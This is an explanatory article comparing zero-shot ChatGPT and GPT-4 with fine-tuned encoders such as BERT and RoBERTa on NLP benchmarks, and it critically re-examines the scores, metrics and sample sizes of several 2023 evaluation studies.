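# Zero-shot large language models against fine-tuned smaller models on language tasks, and what evaluations of ChatGPT found

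## What is being compared when a prompted model faces a fine-tuned one?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of getting computers to handle human language. Much of its research uses defined tasks, each with a dataset and a score, such as deciding whether a review is favourable (sentiment classification) or finding the names of people and places in a news story (named entity recognition). From about 2018, the standard way to do such a task well was fine-tuning, which means taking a neural network that has already learned about language from unlabelled text and training it further on examples that people have labelled for that task. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, learn from far more text and follow written instructions, later let users skip the labelled examples. A user describes the task in a sentence or two and reads the answer. After OpenAI released its chatbot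 ChatGPT in 2022, research groups tested it on dozens of existing NLP datasets to see how close it came to the fine-tuned models.

The scores of prompted and fine-tuned models are hard to interpret without knowing how each kind of model produces an answer, so it helps to follow one example through both. The example here is "it's a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth", from SST-2, a collection of lines from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

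### The review goes through a fine-tuned encoder

An encoder is a pretrained network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the encoder from which most later ones descend. Its training text was about 3.3 billion unlabeled words from books and English Wikipedia. The training program chose 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random, and the network had to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. The program replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. The network also had to judge whether one sentence had followed another in the source. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and the larger has 340 million.

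At this stage BERT can fill in blanks, but none of its outputs corresponds to "positive". Devlin and colleagues added one. A special marker goes in front of the review, and the network computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token, the marker included. The marker's vector, C, stands for the whole review. A new output layer W holds one row of weights per label, and the model's answer is

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

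where softmax exponentiates each label's score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. If the review scored 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.05. With two labels the new layer has only 1,536 weights.

Those weights start out meaningless, and so in effect does C, so the model has to learn from labelled reviews. SST-2 supplies 67,000. The penalty for each review is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, and training adjusts all 110 million weights, old and new, to reduce it. Devlin and colleagues went through the data three times in batches of 32, making roughly 6,300 adjustments in no more than an hour on one of Google's specialised chips. On test sentences held back from training, the smaller BERT labelled 93.5% correctly and the larger one 94.9%. The finished classifier can return only the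 probabilities of "positive" and "negative". A different task needs its own labelled data and its own fine-tuned copy.

### The review goes through a prompted LLM

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, sent the same sentence to ChatGPT. Their prompt told the model to label the sentiment of the text as positive or negative, added that "The answer should be exact 'positive' or 'negative'", and ended with the review and the word "Label:". An LLM continues text token by token, and the right continuation here is "positive". The model's weights don't change, and the same model can handle a translation request next.

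The output is free text, though, so the model can answer with something other than the two permitted words. In this test, ChatGPT sometimes answered "neutral" or "mixed" despite the instruction. Someone therefore has to convert the answers into labels, either with a script or by hand. In *ChatGPT*, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) tested the chatbot on 25 tasks. They counted the misspelling "negaitiv" as "negative" and set aside answers that were not on the list of options, such as the emotion "determination". These choices can change a score, as can other parts of the test set-up.

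Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction but no worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few, such as five reviews with their correct labels, placed before the review to be classified. These examples influence that one answer without changing the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning uses labelled examples to change the weights permanently.

### How bare instructions came to work

Zero-shot prompting worked poorly for some time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, did much worse zero-shot than few-shot at reading comprehension and at natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suspected that an instruction without examples looks too little like the text these models are pretrained on. They addressed this with instruction tuning, which fine-tunes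 a model on many tasks at once, with every example phrased as an instruction and its answer.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tuned a Google model of 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets, with ten phrasings of the task for each, and named the result FLAN. For each kind of task tested, a separate copy of the model was tuned without datasets of that kind. The copy tested on inference, for example, was tuned without any inference or paraphrase datasets. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 with examples in the prompt. The comparison uses whichever phrasing did best on development data, which favors FLAN a little, but the margin is wide.

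Wei and colleagues also dealt with stray answers. Earlier work had classified by comparing the probabilities an LLM gave to "yes" and "no". This goes wrong when the model spreads its probability over many ways of saying yes, since each one then gets a low probability. FLAN's prompts instead ended with a list of the permitted answers.

In FLAN's control experiments, tuning on the same data without the instructions gave substantially worse results, so the gain did not come just from training on many tasks. Instruction tuning helped the models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unfamiliar tasks but hurt those of 8 billion and below. It also did little for some tasks. FLAN beat its untuned base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, most of which involved finishing a sentence or paragraph.

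In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains no examples of the task, but the model may have been trained on labelled data. FLAN was trained on a great deal of it for other tasks, and its developers could guarantee that the test tasks were not included. Outside researchers testing ChatGPT could not guarantee this, because they did not choose its training data.

### Which model "ChatGPT" was

ChatGPT was trained in a related but different way. According to OpenAI (2022), its developers started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, fine-tuned it on conversations written by human trainers, and then adjusted it by reinforcement learning, using people's rankings of alternative answers.

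The earliest evaluations used the chatbot on the web because OpenAI did not open its official programming interface until 1 March 2023. Qin and colleagues collected their answers from the preview website between 10 and 31 January 2023. *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports using the "Jan 31 Version". Kocoń and colleagues automated the web service with an unofficial programming interface and up to 20 accounts, and used the official interface only for later experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes gpt-3.5-turbo as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". OpenAI also offered a dated snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and planned to point the undated name at a newer release in April, so two studies of "gpt-3.5-turbo" a few months apart may have tested different models. In Qin and colleagues' tables, "GPT-3.5" means text-davinci-003,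 a related model, not ChatGPT itself.

All of these models are now several generations old. OpenAI is shutting down even GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o in January 2027, and recommends GPT-6-series models in their place. The 2023 scores are still useful as a record of that year's ChatGPT and as evidence about the method of comparison.

### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, works well enough for SST-2, where about half the sentences are positive. It can mislead badly on the many datasets where one class is much larger than the other. Kocoń and colleagues tested ChatGPT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled aggressive or non-aggressive. The test data had 19,823 non-aggressive comments and 3,330 aggressive ones, so a program that always answered "non-aggressive" would be about 86% accurate but useless to a moderator. *A critical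 analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) discusses this problem as the "accuracy paradox".

The usual remedy is to score each class separately. For a given class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

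The F1 score for a class can also be computed from counts, as twice the number of correct predictions of the class divided by the sum of the number of times the model predicted it and the number of times it occurs. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes.

Suppose 14 of 100 comments are aggressive. Classifier A labels every comment "non-aggressive", so it is right about 86. Classifier B flags 20 comments as aggressive and is right about 10 of them. It is also right about 76 of the 80 it doesn't flag, so it has the same accuracy as A. For the aggressive class, A's F1 is 0 and B's is 2 × 10 / (20 + 14), or 0.59.

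| | Accuracy | F1, non-aggressive | F1, aggressive | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 86% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Classifier B | 86% | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Macro-F1 distinguishes the two where accuracy cannot, because it gives the 14 aggressive comments as much weight as the other 86. When classes are tiny, though, a few comments can shift it noticeably. GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, has 1,787 test examples of its most common label and 6 of its rarest, yet each label contributes one twenty-eighth of the score.

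*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that two formulas go by the name macro F1 in the literature, and that they can rank classifiers differently on imbalanced data. The paper recommends the average of per-class F1 scores, the version used in the table above and by Kocoń and colleagues.

### Size and training change together

A typical 2023 evaluation compared ChatGPT, given no examples, with a fine-tuned encoder. Zhong and colleagues, for example, compared it with BERT and its successor RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on the full training data for every task. The models in such a comparison differ both in size and in whether they were trained on the task. OpenAI published little about how it built ChatGPT, but the earlier GPT-3 is about 1,600 times as large as the smaller version of BERT. If the encoder scores higher, the reason may be entirely its labelled data, and a larger model trained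 on the same data might have scored higher still. Separating the effects of size and training requires results for a small and a large model, each with and without training on the task.

The small, untrained case is hard to test because a plain encoder has no output layer for a new task. In *Enabling Natural Zero-Shot Prompting on Encoder Models via Statement-Tuning*, Elshabrawy, Huang and colleagues (2024) solved this by turning every task into the same one. They rewrote each possible answer as a statement, such as "this review is positive" or "this review is negative", and trained RoBERTa on 16 datasets to tell true statements from false ones. Given a new task, the model rates one statement per label and picks the label whose statement seems most likely to be true. They report accuracies for three of the four cells on the same data, here for Amazon product reviews (positive or negative)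 and for short texts labelled by emotion.

| | Not trained on the task | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Small: RoBERTa-large, 355 million parameters | Amazon 95.4%, emotion 50.7% | Amazon 96.5%, emotion 78.2% |
| Large: Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Amazon 94.7%, emotion 51.8% | A fine-tuned LLM (no score in this experiment) |

The usual comparison is between the larger model without task training (bottom left) and the fine-tuned encoder (top right). On emotion, the fine-tuned encoder is 26 points ahead. The left-hand column compares the two models without task training, and there the one with about 200 times the parameters scores only one point higher, so almost all of the gap on this dataset comes from training on the task. On Amazon reviews there is hardly any gap. RoBERTa's zero-shot score on Amazon needs a caveat, because its 16 training datasets included Yelp reviews labelled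 positive or negative. It had therefore already been trained on the same task with reviews from another site, whereas emotion labelling was new to it.

Qin and colleagues collected published scores for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on RTE, a set of 277 test questions about whether one sentence follows from another. PaLM scored 72.9% zero-shot and 95.8% after fine-tuning. Since the model's size didn't change, the 23-point gain came from training on the task. It is far more than chance would produce on a test of that length. More general training also helps. FLAN, an instruction-tuned model a quarter of PaLM's size, scored 84.1% on RTE without being trained on any inference data.

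Some of the "fine-tuned" scores in the ChatGPT studies come from large models. On the SST-2 film reviews, Qin and colleagues compared ChatGPT's 87.6% with 97.5% for a fine-tuned T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the smaller version of BERT.

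## How far behind specialised systems was ChatGPT across 25 tasks?

In early 2023, companies were asking Jan Kocoń's research group in Wrocław, Poland, whether ChatGPT alone could replace their specialised language programs, according to Science in Poland (2023). The group tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks and compared each score with that of the best specialised model they could rebuild or find in the literature. Their paper in *Information Fusion*, "ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none", reports that ChatGPT scored lower on every task, by about a quarter on average. The paper lists every score and the source of each specialised model's score, so readers can check how much the average depends on a few tasks.

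### Which tasks the study used

Most early tests of ChatGPT examined the text it writes, such as summaries and long answers. Kocoń and colleagues instead chose analytical tasks with short answers that a program can score. They sorted these into semantic and pragmatic tasks, following the philosopher Charles Morris, who defined semantics as the study of how signs relate to what they stand for, and pragmatics as how signs relate to the people who interpret them.

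Nine of the 25 tasks were semantic, meaning the answer depends only on the text. Examples are judging whether a sentence is grammatical, identifying which sense of a word is meant, answering questions about a passage, and solving school arithmetic problems. The other 16 were pragmatic, meaning the answer depends on how a reader takes the text. They covered aggression, humour, sarcasm, spam, sentiment and emotion.

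The texts were in English for 23 tasks and in Polish for two. One of the Polish datasets, ClarinEmo, was unpublished, so ChatGPT could not have trained on it. The researchers thought ChatGPT had probably seen most of the other datasets.

Six of the pragmatic rows are "personalised" versions of other tasks. Several people labelled each comment in these datasets, and the usual task is to predict the label the group settled on. In the personalised version, ChatGPT had to predict one particular person's label, usually after seeing up to three other texts that person had labelled. Wikipedia aggression and unhealthy online comments each have one such row. GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, has four, with zero, one, two and three example texts.

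### From test set to relative loss

The web service blocked an account, usually for less than an hour, after about 50 prompts. Even with many accounts, the group could process only 2,000 to 3,000 prompts a day, so it could not use every test set in full. It randomly sampled about 1,000 texts from most of the large sets and used nine smaller sets whole. The main experiments used over 38,000 prompts.

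The samples had nearly the same balance of classes as the full sets, but very few examples of the rarest labels. A sample of 1,000 from the 5,427 GoEmotions test comments would contain about one comment with the rarest label, and the label's share of the macro-F1 score would depend on that one comment.

For each task the researchers tried several prompts on a small validation sample and kept the one with the most stable and accurate answers. Some prompts gave ChatGPT extra help, such as the GoEmotions prompt, which stated how many emotions the annotators had chosen for the comment. The program did not open a new conversation for each text, so earlier questions could affect later answers. The researchers tested this on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. ChatGPT scored 69.2 originally, 68.7 with the same prompts a week later, 69.8 with the questions reordered and 67.2 with a separate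 conversation for each. Differences of a point or two in this study are therefore within its ordinary variation.

To compare tasks with different scores, Kocoń and colleagues used relative loss:

loss = 100% × (S − C) / S

where S is the specialised system's score and C is ChatGPT's. On RTE, the sentence-inference task, S was 92.10 and C was 88.09, which gives 4.01 / 92.10, or 4.35%. The measure grows as the reference score falls. On ClarinEmo ChatGPT was 14.8 points behind a system that scored 68.0, a loss of 21.8%. On choosing an emoji for a tweet it was 14.0 points behind a system that scored only 32.2, and the loss was 43.5%.

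### The 25 results

The table is sorted from smallest loss to largest. "Own run" means the group trained and tested the reference model itself, and "copied" means it took the score from another paper. The labels follow the paper's main table. Most scores are macro-F1 and some are accuracy.

| Task | Group | ChatGPT | Specialised system | Loss | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (RTE) | Semantic | 88.1 | 92.1 | 4.35% | Copied |
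| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | Semantic | 80.8 | 86.4 | 6.46% | Copied |
| Sarcastic tweets | Pragmatic | 49.9 | 53.6 | 6.89% | Own run |
| Aggressive comments | Pragmatic | 69.1 | 74.5 | 7.19% | Own run |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | Semantic | 76.4 | 84.7 | 9.86% | Own run |
| Aggressive comments, personalised | Pragmatic | 72.6 | 81.0 | 10.44% | Own run |
| Unhealthy comments | Pragmatic | 45.2 | 51.0 | 11.28% | Own run |
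| Word sense, chosen from a list | Semantic | 73.3 | 83.2 | 11.90% | Copied |
| Tweet sentiment | Pragmatic | 63.3 | 72.1 | 12.14% | Own run |
| Humour | Pragmatic | 86.5 | 98.5 | 12.21% | Own run |
| Same word sense in two texts (WiC) | Semantic | 64.6 | 74.0 | 12.73% | Copied |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Semantic | 71.4 | 83.2 | 14.18% | Copied |
| Stance in tweets | Semantic | 56.4 | 67.4 | 16.29% | Own run |
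| Pronoun inference (WNLI) | Semantic | 81.7 | 97.9 | 16.56% | Copied |
| Spam text messages | Pragmatic | 82.7 | 99.4 | 16.85% | Own run |
| Emotion in Polish opinions (ClarinEmo) | Pragmatic, emotion | 53.2 | 68.0 | 21.77% | Own run |
| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | Semantic | 69.2 | 90.8 | 23.74% | Copied |
| Unhealthy comments, personalised | Pragmatic | 54.0 | 70.9 | 23.83% | Own run |
| Sentiment of Polish reviews (PolEmo) | Pragmatic, emotion | 44.1 | 76.4 | 42.33% | Own run |
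| Emoji for a tweet | Pragmatic, emotion | 18.2 | 32.2 | 43.51% | Own run |
| GoEmotions | Pragmatic, emotion | 25.6 | 52.8 | 51.56% | Own run |
| GoEmotions, personalised, no examples | Pragmatic, emotion | 23.7 | 54.5 | 56.44% | Copied |
| GoEmotions, personalised, three examples | Pragmatic, emotion | 23.4 | 66.1 | 64.58% | Copied |
| GoEmotions, personalised, two examples | Pragmatic, emotion | 20.3 | 66.1 | 69.23% | Copied |
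| GoEmotions, personalised, one example | Pragmatic, emotion | 19.0 | 66.1 | 71.26% | Copied |

Across the 25 tasks, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 56.5 and the specialised systems averaged 73.7. ChatGPT's average loss per task, relative to those systems, was 25.5%.

The paper counts eight of the 25 tasks as emotion tasks. ChatGPT's mean loss is 52.6% on these and 12.8% on the other 17. The grouping is a little inconsistent, since the Polish review sentiment task (42.3%) counts as an emotion task and the English tweet sentiment task (12.1%) doesn't.

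The eight emotion tasks, all classed as pragmatic, account for the gap between ChatGPT's mean loss on pragmatic tasks (32.6%) and on semantic tasks (12.9%). The other eight pragmatic tasks, which cover aggression, humour, sarcasm, spam, unhealthy comments and tweet sentiment, have a mean loss of 12.6%. ChatGPT's problems were largely confined to emotion and Polish reviews, and beyond those, whether a task is semantic or pragmatic predicts little about the size of the loss.

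Among the semantic tasks, ChatGPT's largest loss was on SQuAD, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with similar-looking ones that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. ChatGPT recognised only 76 of the 300 unanswerable questions in the sample and made up answers to the other 224.

### One dataset fills five rows

GoEmotions supplies one ordinary row and four personalised ones, and the four personalised rows have the four largest losses in the study. They are 16% of the rows and contribute 41% of the total loss. Leaving them out changes the average a good deal:

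- All 25 rows: 637.58 / 25 = 25.5%
- The four personalised GoEmotions rows: 56.44 + 71.26 + 69.23 + 64.58 = 261.51
- The other 21 rows: (637.58 − 261.51) / 21 = 376.07 / 21 = 17.9%

The median over all 25 rows, which a few extreme values can't inflate, is 16.3%. Also removing the two other personalised rows, leaving one row for each of the 19 datasets, gives a mean of 18.0%. So for a typical dataset in this collection, ChatGPT scored about a sixth below the reference.

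There is a reasonable argument for keeping the four rows, because predicting one person's reactions is a real task and ChatGPT was bad at it. ChatGPT's losses on them are so large mainly because the specialised model's macro-F1 rose from 54.5 to 66.1 when it had information about the person, while ChatGPT's was 23.7 with no examples and 23.4 with three. Kocoń and colleagues do report a gain of about four points from three examples, but in accuracy. Still, the four rows are near-copies of one task, so they shouldn't count four times in an average over tasks.

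ChatGPT is still weak on emotion tasks after the correction. The four remaining emotion rows have a mean loss of 39.8%, about three times the figure for the non-emotion tasks.

### Did ChatGPT fall further behind on harder tasks?

Kocoń and colleagues defined a task's difficulty as 100 minus the specialised system's score, and found a correlation of 0.46 between difficulty and ChatGPT's loss. They concluded that ChatGPT fell further behind on harder tasks, but warned that 25 tasks is a small sample.

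I would put little weight on this.

A low reference score both makes a task count as "difficult" and inflates the relative loss, which is the gap divided by that score. When the loss is measured as the plain gap in points, the correlation over the same 25 rows drops to 0.21, and it is about zero if the four personalised GoEmotions rows are also excluded. The study therefore gives no good evidence that ChatGPT's gap in points widened with difficulty. It does show a wide gap on emotion tasks, several of which have low reference scores.

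### Where the reference scores came from

The main table marks 11 of the 25 reference scores as copied from other papers. The true number is probably 12, because the table lists the RACE accuracy of 84.71 as the group's own result, while the appendix gives that figure only as a published score and reports no run by the group. Four of the copied scores aren't examples of a small fine-tuned model beating a large prompted one.

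The clearest case is GSM8K, where the reference system was itself a prompted LLM. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports its score of 83.2%. The researchers gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 several prompts, each with eight worked examples, and collected 100 solutions to every problem. A small encoder, fine-tuned on solutions to 1,000 training problems, estimated how likely each solution was to be right, and the system chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. With five examples per prompt, a single solution from code-davinci-002 was right 55.3% of the time. ChatGPT got 71.4% from one attempt per problem with no worked examples, 14 points above the best fine-tuned result that Li and colleagues list (57%). The claim that ChatGPT lost on every task therefore holds only because the GSM8K reference was another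 prompted LLM, with many sampled solutions and a verifier to choose among them.

The references for RTE and WiC are the scores of a fine-tuned model from *ST-MoE* (2022). It has 4.1 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as the smaller version of BERT. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, it needs about as much computation per text as an ordinary model with 0.8 billion. The paper's ordinary model of that size, fine-tuned on the same mixture of tasks, also beat ChatGPT, scoring 91.0% on RTE and 70.4% on WiC against ChatGPT's 88.1% and 64.6%. *ST-MoE* lists fine-tuned scores higher than the references, 94.1% on RTE and 77.9% on WiC, but these were measured on separate test data.

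For WNLI, a set of 71 questions about what a pronoun refers to, Kocoń and colleagues cite *Beyond English-Centric Bitexts for Better Multilingual Language Representation Learning* (Patra, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) for the 97.9% reference score. That paper presents multilingual encoders of up to 2.1 billion parameters and tests them in English on SQuAD and eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, but not on WNLI. The score must come from other test data, since 69 right answers out of 71 make 97.2% and 70 make 98.6%. Its link to the cited model is doubtful.

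For the remaining seven copied scores, the group cites papers on fine-tuned models, such as the encoder DeBERTaV3 for SQuAD. Most of the comparison therefore does set ChatGPT against specialised systems, although those systems vary widely in size.

Most of the group's own runs came close to the published scores where the paper gives both (98.5 against 98.6 for humour, 32.2 against 34 for emoji), but its rebuilt sarcasm model reached a macro-F1 of 53.6, while the original paper reported 95.5. Sarcastic and ordinary tweets are about equally common in that dataset, so the rebuilt model's accuracy of 52.7% and ChatGPT's 50.0% were both little better than chance. The reported loss of 6.9% is one of the smallest in the study, but readers can learn almost nothing about either model from it. Measured against the published score, the loss would be 47.8%. The prompt partly explains ChatGPT's result,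 because the examples in the appendix ask whether a tweet is "funny" or "not funny" rather than whether it is sarcastic.

Correcting these errors would not obviously raise or lower the 17.9% average loss. A fine-tuned reference for GSM8K would lower it, and the published reference for sarcasm would raise it.

### When the labels are open to dispute

On subjective tasks, ChatGPT may score low because it misread the text or because it interpreted the text differently from the annotators. To distinguish these cases, a psychologist and a linguist, both experienced annotators, reviewed texts for which ChatGPT's label differed from the dataset's, 100 from each of four datasets. They could accept either label, both or neither.

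| Dataset | Dataset's label accepted | ChatGPT's label accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive comments | 68% | 51% |
| Tweet sentiment | 69% | 55% |
| GoEmotions | 61% | 73% |
| Unhealthy comments | 43% | 81% |

On GoEmotions, where ChatGPT's loss was over 50%, the experts found its answer acceptable in nearly three quarters of the disagreements. Many of these were comments that people had labelled neutral and ChatGPT had given an emotion. A fine-tuned model learns from thousands of labels how the dataset's annotators make such distinctions, while a zero-shot model has to guess. Part of the gap on emotion therefore comes from not knowing the dataset's conventions. This still matters to users who need labels consistent with existing ones, but much less to those who only want a defensible reading of each text. The experts checked a small sample of 100 texts per dataset, and two judges can share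 a bias.

ChatGPT's mistakes also leaned in one direction. On the aggression task, 207 of its 218 disagreements with the annotators must have been comments that people found harmless and ChatGPT called aggressive. The paper describes them as aggressive comments that ChatGPT missed, but only about one comment in seven was aggressive, so the sample of 987 can't have contained 207. Reading them as false alarms also fits the paper's remark that ChatGPT tended to judge texts more negatively than people did.

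### The check with GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4, ChatGPT's more advanced successor, in March 2023. At the time, OpenAI limited users to 25 GPT-4 prompts every three hours, so Kocoń and colleagues repeated only five tasks on it, using the same prompts.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Specialised system | GPT-4's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 88.1 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 0.9% |
| WNLI | 81.7 | 91.6 | 97.9 | 6.4% |
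| SQuAD | 69.2 | 76.3 | 90.8 | 16.0% |
| GoEmotions | 25.6 | 23.1 | 52.8 | 56.3% |
| PolEmo | 44.1 | 41.0 | 76.4 | 46.3% |

GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT on all three semantic tasks. On RTE it was about two questions out of 277 short of the reference. Its ten-point gain on WNLI is a difference of seven questions, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. It did slightly worse than ChatGPT on the two emotion tasks, and the mean loss over the five tasks fell only from 27.7% to 25.2%.

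The researchers picked the prompts by testing them on ChatGPT, which may have lowered GPT-4's scores. The prompt could matter more than the model here. In a separate trial, rewording the PolEmo prompt raised ChatGPT's score by as much as 14.8 points, while switching to GPT-4 with the original wording lowered the score by 3.1 points.

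## Did the other broad tests of ChatGPT agree?

Four other groups tested ChatGPT on collections of existing language tasks in 2023 and compared it with fine-tuned models. Like Kocoń and colleagues, they found that it trailed the best specialised systems on most tasks. They were less clear on whether it could match an ordinary encoder that takes an hour to fine-tune. The quality of their evidence also varies, from 50 test items per task in one study to several thousand in another.

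### ChatGPT and BERT on GLUE

At the time, many researchers believed that GPT-style models wrote well but understood text worse than even BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. Zhong and colleagues tested this belief by comparing ChatGPT with four fine-tuned encoders, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on GLUE. Its eight tasks cover film-review sentiment, grammatical acceptability, whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing, how similar two sentences are, and whether one text supports or answers another. ChatGPT received a one-sentence prompt and no examples. They had asked ChatGPT to propose five prompts for each kind of task. In a trial on sentiment, the five scored about the same, so they picked one prompt per task.

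| Task | Test items | ChatGPT | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 50 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 50 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Sentence paraphrase (MRPC) | 50 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 50 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 92.9 |
| Question paraphrase (QQP) | 50 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Inference, familiar genres (MNLI matched) | 75 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 88.0 |
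| Inference, new genres (MNLI mismatched) | 75 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 50 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 94.0 |
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 50 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 84.0 |
| GLUE average | | 78.7 | 79.2 | 87.8 |

The CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies. The average also includes F1 scores for the two paraphrase sets and a second correlation for STS-B. On this evidence, zero-shot ChatGPT was level with the weakest of the four encoders. The other two encoders, RoBERTa-base and BERT-large, averaged 84.7 and 85.4.

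The weak point is the number of test items. Because access to ChatGPT was limited, the group drew only 25 items at random for each class from GLUE's development sets, which makes 50 for a task with two possible answers. ChatGPT got 44 of its 50 RTE questions right, or 88%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n items is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.88 and n = 50, the standard error is 0.046 and the margin is 0.09, so ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be from 79% to 97%. Wilson's interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 76% to 94%. Both ranges include the scores of BERT-large (82%) and RoBERTa-large (84%) on the same 50 questions, and those scores are about as uncertain as ChatGPT's. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,000 questions, roughly the sample size Kocoń and colleagues used for their larger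 test sets.

The encoders' scores are noisy too. BERT-base got 44 of the 50 SST-2 sentences right here, or 88%, but its developers had measured 93.5% on GLUE's own test sentences. ChatGPT got 46 right, so its apparent win over BERT-base on sentiment came down to two sentences and would have disappeared if BERT-base had matched its published score.

Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and reran ChatGPT on the whole RTE development set, where it scored 83.8%, down from 88.0% on the sample. They found the check reassuring because prompts with worked reasoning helped on both the sample and the full set. But adding one example to the prompt lowered its score by eight points on the sample and only 0.4 on the full set. They also did not report the encoders' scores on the full set, so ChatGPT's lead over RoBERTa-large on RTE remains unconfirmed.

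The GLUE average is steadier than any single task score because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If each of the eight scores is uncertain by about ten points, their mean is uncertain by about 10 / √8, or 3.5 points, and the difference between two such means by about five. RoBERTa-large's nine-point lead over ChatGPT is larger than that, but the half-point gap between ChatGPT and BERT-base is well within it and amounts to two questions on one 50-item task.

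### The claimed lead on inference

Zhong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that ChatGPT beat all the BERT-style models on inference tasks "by a large margin". Their results support this for BERT-base on RTE, where ChatGPT got 44 questions right and BERT-base got 35. But ChatGPT led RoBERTa-large by two questions on RTE and one on matched MNLI, which uses texts from the same genres as the training data.

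ChatGPT had no lead on mismatched MNLI, whose texts come from other genres. It got 61 of 75 questions right, and the four encoders got between 62 and 68. Across both halves of MNLI, ChatGPT got 128 of 150, the same as BERT-large, and RoBERTa-large got 134. Zhong and colleagues also listed QNLI among the inference tasks when they described their data. On QNLI, ChatGPT tied with BERT-base and trailed the other three encoders by six to ten points.

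With no training on the task, ChatGPT seems to have been about as good at inference as an encoder fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples (MNLI has about 390,000). That was impressive for a prompted model in early 2023, but it beat only BERT-base by a large margin, and only on one task.

ChatGPT's weakness on paraphrases has better support. It judged 33 of the 50 MRPC pairs correctly and BERT-base judged 45, a gap too wide for chance to explain easily. Both models recognised 22 of the 25 true paraphrases, so the whole difference came from the other 25 pairs, 14 of which ChatGPT wrongly accepted as paraphrases. In the failures that Zhong and colleagues printed, both sentences described a rise or both described a fall, but with different figures. Similarly, on sentence similarity, ChatGPT's ratings were furthest from the human ones for pairs with little meaning in common.

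Sampling equally from each class made the MRPC gap look bigger than it would on the full dataset, where about two thirds of the pairs are true paraphrases. ChatGPT scored 88% on paraphrases and 44% on the other pairs. Weighting those scores by the full dataset's mix gives about 73%, against 89% for BERT-base, which shrinks the gap from 24 points to 16. Both gaps are correct, but only the smaller one is comparable with published MRPC accuracies.

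### Twenty datasets, seven with a fine-tuned rival

Qin and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation, with over 19,000 test items from 20 datasets, compared with about 500 items in the GLUE study. They mostly used whole test sets. Their paper has two versions with the same title. The earlier one, based on answers from January 2023, gives ChatGPT 87.6% on SST-2. For the later one, the group reran the tests on gpt-3.5-turbo between 15 and 21 June 2023 and got 93.7%, which is 53 more correct answers on the same 872 sentences. Any citation of ChatGPT's SST-2 score from this study therefore needs to specify the version.

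The June results on four of the tasks are below. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in MuTual the model picks the right next line of a conversation from four options. The margins on ChatGPT's scores use the same formula as above.

| Task | Test items | ChatGPT | Best other zero-shot model | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 85.9 ± 4.1 | FLAN, 84.1 | PaLM, 95.8 |
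| BoolQ | 3,270 | 87.3 ± 1.1 | PaLM, 88.0 | T5-11B, 91.2 |
| MuTual | 886 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | GPT-3.5, 75.2 | BiDeN, 93.5 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 93.7 ± 1.6 | FLAN, 94.6 | T5-11B, 97.5 |

ChatGPT lost to the best fine-tuned system on all four, with relative losses of 10.3%, 4.3%, 18.5% and 3.9%. It was near the top of the zero-shot models but did not clearly lead them. On RTE it beat FLAN by five questions out of 277, although Qin and colleagues described its result as much better than that of the other zero-shot models. FLAN and PaLM were slightly ahead on SST-2 and BoolQ.

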